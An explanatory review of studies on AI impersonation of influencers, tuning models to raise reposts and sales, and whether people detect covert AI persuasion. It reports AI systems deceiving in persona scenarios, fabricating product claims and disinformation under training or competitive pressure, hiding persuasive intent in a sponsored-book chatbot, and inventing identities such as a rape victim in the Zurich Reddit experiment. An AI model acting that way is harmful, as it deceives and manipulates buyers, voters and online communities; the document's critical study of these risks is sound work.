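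The developers also recruited nine CMoney employees who had worked with one of the influencers for several years. In one exercise, the employees ranked three replies to the same comment by how closely they resembled the influencer's own. One reply came from SIBPersona, one from a rival system, and one from the real influencer, but the employees believed that all three were generated. The developers then excluded anyone who had ranked the real reply last more than 30% of the time, which they treated as a sign of unreliability. Among the three employees who remained, SIBPersona and the real influencer tied at 0.71, on a scale where 1 means always ranked first.

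The tie rests on ten comments and three people, so it is weak evidence that the generated replies were as good as real ones. The exclusions may be more revealing, because an employee had to rank the real reply last at least four times to be excluded, and random ranking would do so about three times on average. The six excluded employees may have been careless, or they may have been unable to tell a colleague's very short replies from a machine's, which would make impersonation easier.

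In a larger exercise, the remaining three employees rated 90 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. SIBPersona averaged 3.68 and plain retrieval 3.67, so the advantage SIBPersona had in GPT-4.1's evaluation disappeared. The exercise may have been too small to detect fine differences, as the developers suggest.

The correlation between GPT-4.1's overall scores and the employees' was 0.561, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so one set of scores accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.576 for style alone, but only 0.289 for reaction. SIBPersona's main innovation is its treatment of reactions, where human judgment supports the automatic scores least.

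No one asked followers whether the replies seemed genuine. The replies were also short, averaging roughly 8 to 34 characters, while the same influencers' posts averaged 272 to 953. A sponsored post has to describe a product and give a believable reason for liking it, and SIBPersona's results don't show that it could do this. Replies can still sell things, for example by recommending an app when a follower asks which one the influencer uses. In the RedNote study, the best detector's most common error was missing clues in the comments.

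### Whether acquaintances are fooled

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, tested whether people could tell someone they knew from an imitation. They used the message histories of 12 people to build imitations of them, with consent from everyone in the conversations used. Then 114 participants held three-minute text chats with either a person they knew or an imitation of that person, and afterwards said which they thought it was.

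Some imitations used a general chatbot given a sample of the person's messages. Others used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on the person's messages. Most could also look up facts from past conversations.

| Participants chatted with | Share of chats in which they judged it human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% |
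| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 42.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The best imitation therefore passed in slightly under half of its chats. The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones sounded better but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Memory added only about two percentage points to the best result, well within the margin of error. (The version of IMPersona that SIBPersona outscored used prompting, so SIBPersona has not been shown to beat the fine-tuned models.)

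Participants mistook the real person for an AI in nearly 30% of chats. They knew they might be talking to a machine and were looking for signs of one. Followers scrolling through a feed have had no such warning, so they may be easier to fool. Participants could also reliably expose the imitations by asking about current events or the person's surroundings, which a follower reading a post has less opportunity to do.

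Other differences make an influencer harder to imitate. The fine-tuned models learned from private messages, which an outsider would not normally have. Participants who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, while even siblings could struggle if they rarely texted. Followers who read an influencer every day may be similarly good at spotting a fake. Followers can also warn each other, so a fake that fools 44% of them might soon be exposed if one of the others comments on it.

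*Who are you?* (2026) points out that IMPersona also had no human impersonators for comparison. Without them, the experiment can't show whether a model imitates someone better than a friend or a ghostwriter would. A fraudster with one valuable target could write the posts by hand. The model's advantage is clearest when there are many targets or many followers to answer.

### Longer texts

Longer texts give an imitator more chances to make a mistake. Researchers usually test imitations with authorship verification software, which judges whether two texts have the same author.

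*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each model saw five examples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, which it had to write in that person's style. Software for identifying authors matched 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles to the person being imitated, but only 17% to 21% of the blog posts. The rate for emails was about the same as for news articles, and the rate for forum posts was between those for news and blogs.

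On news articles, the models scored 93% to 94% even without examples of the journalist's writing, probably because the summary revealed the journalist's usual subject. The news result is therefore weak evidence that they can imitate a person's style. Blogs depend more on personal style and are closer to what influencers write. On blogs, examples of the blogger's writing roughly doubled the success rate from 8–10%, but most attempts still failed.

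Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used product reviews, the closest texts to sponsored posts in any of these studies. Six models were each given three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers, picked for their unusually consistent styles, and had to review a different kind of product in the same reviewer's style. An imitation succeeded if its similarity to the reviewer's real texts passed a threshold chosen to distinguish texts by the same author from texts by different authors.

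GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, largely by copying. On average, between three and four sentences in each of its reviews matched the reviewer's own word for word, and telling it not to copy made almost no difference.

Copying an influencer's sentences is a kind of cheating in a study of style, but an impersonator might not mind it, since followers may take a familiar phrase as proof that a post is genuine. Copying also gives platforms something to look for, because software can easily find sentences that a new account has taken from an established one.

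Reviewers with more consistent styles were also easier to imitate, even within this unusually consistent group. Influencers who keep to a recognisable style may be easier to imitate for the same reason, though Gupta and Ishihara did not test influencers.

GPT-4o's imitations also failed to get past authorship verification software in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). But Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. Their own tests used models available in January 2026, and today's best models are considerably more capable.

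These results show more about whether a platform's software could detect an imitation than about whether a follower would. Verification software compares statistical patterns that few readers would consciously notice, so an imitation can fail its test and still convince a fan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale test with human readers, and Gupta and Ishihara also relied on software. The evidence that models can fool people who know the target comes mainly from IMPersona's short chats. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with full sponsored posts in a known influencer's voice.

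### Safeguards and who they bind

SIBPersona's developers recommend three conditions for anyone who deploys such a system:

- The company should create personas internally, and only for influencers who have explicitly authorised them.
- A person should review replies before publication, especially sensitive ones.
- Influencers should be able to deactivate their persona or withdraw consent.

These terms are reasonable for a company that works with influencers, but they don't bind someone who builds a similar system without consent. An impersonator has already ignored the need for authorisation, and a human reviewer working for a fraudster would only make the fraud more convincing. The right to withdraw is no use to an influencer who doesn't know the persona exists.

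The developers also kept the influencers' data private, although they published their code. Outsiders therefore have no ready-made collection, but much of what influencers write is public. The six influencers in the study each wrote, on average, 500 replies in about two months. Shi and colleagues needed 500 examples to match their best prompted model, though their examples came from private messages, and public replies may work less well. Platforms can make bulk collection harder, which would at least slow an impersonator.

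Models' refusals offered little protection in *IMPersona*, as all the models Shi and colleagues tested eventually took part in scenarios where the persona deceived someone for money. Newer models may refuse more often, but a provider cannot supervise a downloaded model running on someone else's computer.

Identity verification is a more serious obstacle, because an honestly run check would stop an impersonator from registering under the influencer's name. The impersonator would have to use a lookalike account or take over the real one. A familiar voice on a lookalike account could reassure followers when there is no badge to check, as with most small influencers. If the real account is stolen, followers could take longer to realise that someone else is posting when the imitation is convincing.

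## Language models tuned for reposts and sales

Sellers mainly want people to share a post and buy the product, though sounding like a particular influencer may also make the post seem trustworthy. Researchers have tried to make language models better at getting shares and sales, sometimes by showing them popular posts and sometimes by training them on an audience's choices. If this works, more people could see a covert advertisement, a higher proportion of them could buy, or both.

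A post's popularity depends heavily on who posts it, so the effect of its wording is hard to isolate. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) therefore compared tweets from the same company. Most of their 1.6 million pairs were similar tweets that one account had posted within 45 days of each other, one with clearly more likes than the other. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on these pairs and entered it in a tournament judged by another language model. The best version scored 1,299 and GPT-4 scored 1,213, so the judge would be expected to pick the smaller model's tweet about 62% of the time. But the judge had been trained on the same collection, including the test tweets, and may have favoured patterns that the fine-tuned model learned there. Its choices are also only predictions of what Twitter users would like.

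### Rewriting Weibo posts

In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could rewrite a user's post so that more people would repost it. They used 6,112 posts and 13,863 users from an existing dataset on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They tested three small models, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Mistral, which are all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers gave the models instructions and sometimes examples, but no extra training. They left out Llama 2 because it often refused the task.

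Nobody posted the rewritten versions. Instead, the researchers estimated how far each one would spread. They began by training a small neural network to predict whether a particular reader would repost a particular post. The network represents the reader, the author and the text as lists of 32 numbers, and combines them:

**repost probability = sigmoid(sum of reader × author × text over the 32 positions)**

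The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula includes the author because people may repost something from one account that they would ignore from another. The training label was 1 for users who reposted a post and 0 for followers who did not. For each post, the researchers kept only two of the followers who ignored it. This made the data manageable, but it probably made the predicted probabilities much too high, since most followers ignore most posts. The relative differences between versions of a post are therefore more informative than the absolute probabilities.

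The researchers used these probabilities in a simulation called the independent cascade model. In each run, the author posts, and each follower reposts with the predicted probability. Everyone who reposts gets one chance to pass the post to each of their own followers, and the run ends when nobody new reposts. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for each post and averaged the number of users involved.

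A network of four people shows how it works. Ben and Cai follow Ana, and Dee follows Ben and Cai but not Ana. Suppose that every repost probability is 20%:

- Ben and Cai each repost Ana's post with probability 0.2, which makes 0.4 reposts on average.
- Dee reposts it through Ben with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and through Cai with the same probability. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078.
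- Ana can therefore expect about 0.48 reposts.

If better wording raises every probability to 30%, the same calculation gives 0.6 + (1 − 0.91²), or about 0.77 reposts. The probabilities rise by 50% but reposts rise by 61%, because the better wording helps again at the second step. If Ana had no followers, she would get no reposts however good the wording was.

In the full simulation, the original posts reached an average of 121.92 users. All the rewriting methods increased this:

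| What the model saw besides the post | Phi-2 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122.97 | 140.43 | 139.18 | 10.1% |
| Popular and unpopular posts, chosen at random | 137.75 | 145.24 | 141.68 | 16.1% |
| Popular and unpopular posts on similar subjects | 133.96 | 144.83 | 139.31 | 14.3% |
| Posts chosen at random from the whole collection | 135.79 | 148.48 | 145.42 | 17.5% |
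| Posts that the author's audience had reposted | 136.62 | 146.69 | 141.88 | 16.3% |
| Posts that the most influential audience members had reposted | 131.88 | 144.69 | 140.68 | 14.1% |
| A summary of the audience's interests | 131.44 | 144.93 | 143.49 | 14.8% |
| A summary weighted towards influential members | 129.00 | 143.44 | 139.16 | 12.5% |

(The paper gives the first two averages as 10.73% and 16.77%, which don't match its own figures for the three models.)

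The largest gain was 21.8%, when Phi-3 was given three random posts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that information about the audience helps, because every method that used it did better on average than the bare instruction. But random posts did at least as well on average as posts from the author's own audience. The instruction apparently still described the random posts as ones the audience had interacted with, so they make a good control. The models may simply have benefited from examples of Weibo posts. The published averages have no margins of error, so the difference between 17.5% and 16.3% could easily be noise. Either way, an advertiser might get most of the benefit without knowing anything about the influencer's followers.

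How far a post spread depended heavily on the user's follower count. When the researchers divided users into three equal groups by followers, the top group's posts spread furthest. Rewriting also increased that group's spread by the largest percentage with nearly every method, which widened the gap between popular and unpopular accounts.

All of this depends on the predicted probabilities, which matched real reposting better than simpler rules such as giving everyone the same probability. But that comparison used posts written by people, and a rewrite might raise the predicted probabilities without appealing to readers. The simulation also left out recommendation feeds.

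### Training on simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two downloadable models with 8 billion parameters each, to win over an audience, and then checked whether the models had become less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for politicians and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material in each case.

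For sales, the training worked as follows:

1. The model reads a product description and writes two pitches, reasoning in writing before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches, comment on them and choose which product to buy. GPT-4o-mini plays all the customers, using a short biography for each.
3. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers keep the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other. They then train the model to produce the winning text.
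4. Text feedback adds a second task. The model also learns to predict what each customer wrote about the two pitches.

A choice shows only which pitch won, while a comment may show which sentence won it. Text feedback aims to use this extra information. In training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly it predicts the desired text. For text feedback,

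**loss = loss on the winning pitch + λ × loss on the 20 customers' comments**

where λ sets how much the comments count. El and Zou set it to 1. A single training run took one or two hours on one graphics processor, so the method is cheap.

The paper's two sample biographies of simulated customers are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often than the untrained ones.

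To measure the results, the researchers set each trained model against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. They also had GPT-4o check every message for problems:

| Model | Sales: win rate | Sales: misrepresentation | Social media: win rate | Social media: disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 0.91% | 50% | 1.66% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% | 55.4% | 3.97% |
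| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 2.28% | 50% | 7.78% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on people. Participants saw two descriptions of the same product, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

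The result is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treats the 925 answers as independent, although they come from 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions. The published result is 3.78 standard errors away from an even split. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, that figure would fall to about 1.8, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The experiment also compared two machine-written texts, and it recorded what people said they would buy rather than actual purchases.

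### How much dishonesty the training added

The clearest increase in dishonesty was in Qwen's social media posts. Training with text feedback nearly tripled their rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024 news stories. The same training lowered Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular, so it is hard to infer a general rule from these two models.

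For sales, the abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or roughly three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two of the checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the other check. The evidence for an effect is stronger with the customers described by age, income and so on. Llama's rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% when it trained on them, and every check of the trained model gave a higher rate than any check of the untrained one.

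The abstract also pairs some of its gains with harms from a different model or training method:

| Claim in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 5.7% more |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.2% more disinformation, 8.5% more populism |
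| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | The same |

The gains are also percentage points above a 50% win rate. "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of contests in which each customer had to buy one of two products, whereas a real shopper can buy neither.

The checks for dishonesty are crude as well. A social media post counted as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the news story, even if the figure was true. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The check would miss an invented quotation or personal experience, which matter more in influencer advertising. The sales check covered unfair or deceptive practices in general, and flagged a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product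 description didn't mention the material. For each of these two checks, the researchers labelled 20 examples by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18.

If the rates are roughly right, dishonesty explains little of the gain in popularity. Training added fabricated figures to about 3.1% of Qwen's posts. Even if those posts went from winning half their contests to winning all of them, the overall win rate would rise by only 1.6 points, out of a gain of 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points out of 5.9. The models apparently became more appealing mostly through wording that passed the checks. A seller could therefore remove the false claims and keep most of the benefit, though a covert advertisement would still hide that it was paid for.

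Later studies give mixed evidence on whether commercial training makes models dishonest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of training towards business goals raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which was not a statistically clear effect. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acting as competing merchants fabricated product claims far more often than El and Zou's models did. Under pressure to win, they did so at rates between 43% and 93%, even when instructed to be honest. Only a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation reduced the rate much, and only in two of the models. Competitive pressure may therefore be more dangerous than El and Zou's kind of training.

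When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it blocked the election material but accepted the sales and social media tasks. After rejection fine-tuning, the sales version won 58% of its contests.

### Tests on real platforms

Tests with simulated customers and reposts don't show whether tuned text works on people using a real platform. The best evidence comes from Facebook, where a tool suggests alternative wordings to advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-week experiment in 2024 that randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one of two models. The control model was trained to imitate a selected set of advertisements, and the other, AdLlama, was trained further on what people clicked.

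Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, built AdLlama using past advertisements that differed only in their text. They trained a scoring model to predict which wording would get more clicks. They then had AdLlama generate many texts and trained it to get higher scores, with a penalty for overly long texts. In principle, anyone with enough records of which posts people clicked could do something similar.

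Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) 6.7% higher than those with the control model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The published margin of error for that increase runs from roughly 1% to 13%. The number of views did not detectably change, perhaps because advertisers pay for views and better wording doesn't enlarge their budgets. The experiment compared two language models and counted clicks, so it can't show how either model compares with a skilled copywriter or how many people bought anything.

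Another live test found a smaller commercial effect. *RedOne 2.0* (2025) describes a model that rewrote the titles of users' posts on a large social platform. Over several weeks and millions of posts, the platform's measure of value to advertisers rose by 0.43%. Human reviewers found 25.8% more titles that invited interaction, but some rewrites lost important details. For example, the model replaced a warning about buying the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto with advice to avoid pitfalls on a trip to the Kansai region, without mentioning the card.

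### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

Many people already use language models to write posts, so researchers can also study how those posts perform. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses 995,629 public LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. Detection software scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it.

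The main analysis compared posts by the same author, because people with large followings may use AI more or less than average, which would make comparisons between authors misleading. It covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. When a post's AI score was 0.1 higher, it received 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments), or about 16% more over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

Most of this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for ten features of the posts. Together, the features explained 92.4% of it:

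- Length explained 59.9%. AI-assisted posts were longer, and a post twice as long as an author's others got 24% more engagement.
- Links explained 34.0%. AI-assisted posts contained fewer links, and posts with a link got 17% less engagement.
- Requests to comment, share or follow, together with closing questions, explained 4.8%.
- Formatting and tone worked slightly in the opposite direction.

The finding about links is a problem for influencers on commission, who often need a link in the post and so can't gain engagement by leaving it out. Writing a longer post is easier, but the study can't show that lengthening a post would make it more popular. People may write more, and ask AI for help, when they have something important to announce. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people who care more about going viral may be more likely to use AI. The study is observational, so it can't separate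 the effect of AI from people's reasons for using it.

The detector also mistakenly put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release in its highest category, AI-generated text. The posts studied were ordinary LinkedIn posts rather than covert advertisements, so their engagement may be a poor guide to sales.

Wu and colleagues also followed authors over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, and their posts received 5.6% more engagement. But authors whose scores fell by as much also posted 4.5% more often, so AI probably doesn't account for all the extra posting. The groups differed more in engagement, which fell by 6.4% among authors whose AI scores fell.

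Audience size mattered far more than AI use. In the same analysis, doubling an author's followers was associated with about 63% more engagement, while going from the bottom to the top of the AI scale was associated with about the same increase as having 24% more followers. This comparison is rough because follower counts were missing for most posts.

### Accounts with and without an audience

In these studies, tuning improved the response to posts by a modest percentage, and the same percentage gain adds more for an account that already has many viewers. In the earlier example, one post from a well-known influencer led to 500 purchases, and 1,000 posts from obscure accounts led to 50 in total. If purchases rose by the 6.7% that AdLlama achieved for clicks, the influencer would gain about 34 buyers and the obscure accounts about 3. If the number of viewers also rose by 21.8%, the largest gain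 in the Weibo simulation, the influencer would have about 650 buyers, still ten times the obscure accounts' total of about 65.

Real influencers who hide payments are therefore likely to benefit most, since they have loyal followers and can see which earlier posts those followers responded to. Identity verification can't stop them from hiding payments. Someone who steals an established account would benefit in the same way until they lost control of it.

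A person without an audience can still tune a model. Singh and colleagues used public tweets, El and Zou used simulated customers, and the Weibo rewrites improved with examples chosen at random. But lacking an audience limits what the seller earns. An impostor with a lookalike account and 40 followers would reach hardly anyone through reposts alone, and would need a recommendation feed or paid advertising to reach more people. Better wording could also help a new account attract its first followers, which would matter more than a few extra clicks, but none of these studies followed new accounts.

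## Whether people notice hidden persuasion by a language model

Followers can discount a post they recognise as an advertisement, so a covert advertiser needs them not to notice the selling. Most experiments on whether people notice hidden persuasion by a language model use conversations, in which the model responds to what the person says. Their results apply only partly to influencer posts, which are the same for everyone and which most people read once.

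### A chatbot that recommends books

The closest of these experiments to advertising concerns shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks choose an ebook from a catalogue of 5,495, to receive after the study. They ran two experiments and published their hypotheses for both in advance. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the books' quality can't explain why people chose them.

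Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these had no warning, one had a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one had further instructions to hide its intent.

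| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, the first column would show about 20%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly.

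Participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of participants noticed something, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the detection score of 17.9%.

When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of its users reported bias. Judging from the scores for the search page, about 12% of that page's users also reported bias, although they identified the sponsored books little better than chance. Some of the 14.6% may therefore be people who would suspect any shop of bias.

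Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 41 percentage points above chance under active persuasion and 21 points above chance when the chatbot hid its intent. Concealment roughly halved both this effect and the detection score, a tradeoff that a seller worried about exposure might accept.

### What the labels changed

The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with a change between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about 1, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm. The labelled and unlabelled groups were also in separate experiments about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable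 than one within a single experiment.

The detection score of 35.1% among people shown labels may be low partly because they were asked about bias. Someone can see that a book is sponsored without concluding that the chatbot's advice is slanted, and Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. Some participants may also have missed the labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, 29 of the 60 people who saw answers with a sponsorship disclosure neither noticed it nor clicked on it.

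### How far the result applies to a post

The chatbots praised sponsored books and adapted their pitch to the reader, but the techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This is a correlation, since the chatbots chose their techniques in response to each conversation. Still, an influencer's post usually shows one product, with no alternatives to play down, and it can't be adjusted to each follower's stated preferences.

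The stakes were also low. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and roughly two-thirds did. People might examine a recommendation more carefully if they were about to spend $200 of their own money. Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have valued them less. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

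### Invented people on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind, even partly.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous researchers' summary of their preliminary results, describes three kinds of comment. Generic comments used only the post. Personalised comments also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their past posts. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the system wrote 16 replies, used a language model to choose the best, and published it under one of the researchers' accounts after a delay. A researcher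 reviewed the comments.

The generic comments earned deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the fine-tuned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. According to the summary, users also "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments.

The comparison with human comments is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomized which of the three kinds of generated comment a post received, but not whether it received a human or a generated comment. The human rate covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the system published only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted. The fact that nobody mentioned AI doesn't prove that nobody suspected it, since a suspicious reader could have said nothing.

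After the experiment became public, the forum's moderators released the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using a language model to label their tactics:

- In 42.9% of comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past experience.
- In 46.1%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group.
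- In 64.7%, it appealed to personal experience, and in 74.8% to outside sources such as research or laws.
- Only 3.9% appealed to formal qualifications.

According to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the invented people included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A language model has no past, so every first-person experience it wrote about was made up. In a covert advertisement, the equivalent is an invented story about how a product helped.

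Jaidka and Ahmed note that most human comments in earlier research on the forum did not claim authority. But they did not label human comments from the same discussions, so part of the difference between the human and model-written comments could come from the method. The released comments also don't show which model or which of the three approaches produced each one, and the original experiment did not include a version without invented identities. The analysis can therefore describe what the accounts did, but it can't show that inventing an identity persuaded anyone.

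The experiment counts against the idea that a persuasive post needs a credible account. Reddit lets people use pseudonyms and did not check who ran these accounts, so any credibility had to come from the comments themselves. The forum also came with an audience, because someone who has asked for arguments will probably read the replies. An influencer has to win followers first, and long-standing followers may notice if a new story contradicts an old one.

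Reddit has since announced more checks, which its chief executive says are meant to "confirm humanness", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. They don't verify identity, so a person who posts generated text under a false biography could still pass. Reddit has also offered verified profiles to brands, publishers and creators since late 2025, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports, but other users can join a discussion without one.

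### Objections and the researchers' reply

The main objection to the experiment was that nobody had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says participants must know about the risks even when these are low. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum because its members now have reason to doubt that they are debating people.

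The users had not given informed consent, but the instructions for the model that profiled them said that they had, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible breaches of the law.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against generated comments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members.

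The researchers' argument has some merit, because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. But that is a better reason for withholding some details from volunteers than for inventing a rape victim to argue with strangers. Salvi and colleagues, for example, recruited people who had agreed to join studies involving deception, and told them the truth afterwards.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and Reddit banned the accounts.

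### Eight weeks of quiet political persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a longer period and with consent. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states took part. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They used the chatbot for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and then the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight:

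- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. When a conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes, it could add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation.
- For 1,106 people, it behaved normally.
- For 632 people, it also behaved normally, but they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

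The covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate cannot be distinguished from zero because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned. This was even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant discussion.

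Some people in the covert group did notice something. On a five-point scale, the group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also a little less willing to keep using it. These averages don't show how many people noticed. For example, if noticing the persuasion raised a person's answer by one point, about 13 people in 100 would have noticed it.

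The open conversation was far more obvious. Participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a conversation about autumn on how much the model was trying to persuade them, yet it still changed many minds. As with the labelled books, recognising persuasion did not reliably protect people from it.

### How the results fit together

A chatbot that hid its intent moved book choices by 18 points compared with the search page, while another moved political views by about 1 point in eight weeks. The two experiments gave the model very different opportunities:

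| | Books | Reddit | Basic income, covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject | The shopper | The person seeking counterarguments | Usually the chatbot, in passing |
| Persuasive text | Recommendations throughout the conversation | One comment, typically 226 words | One or two sentences at a time |
| What people had to do | Pick a free book | Award a delta | Change their answer about a policy |
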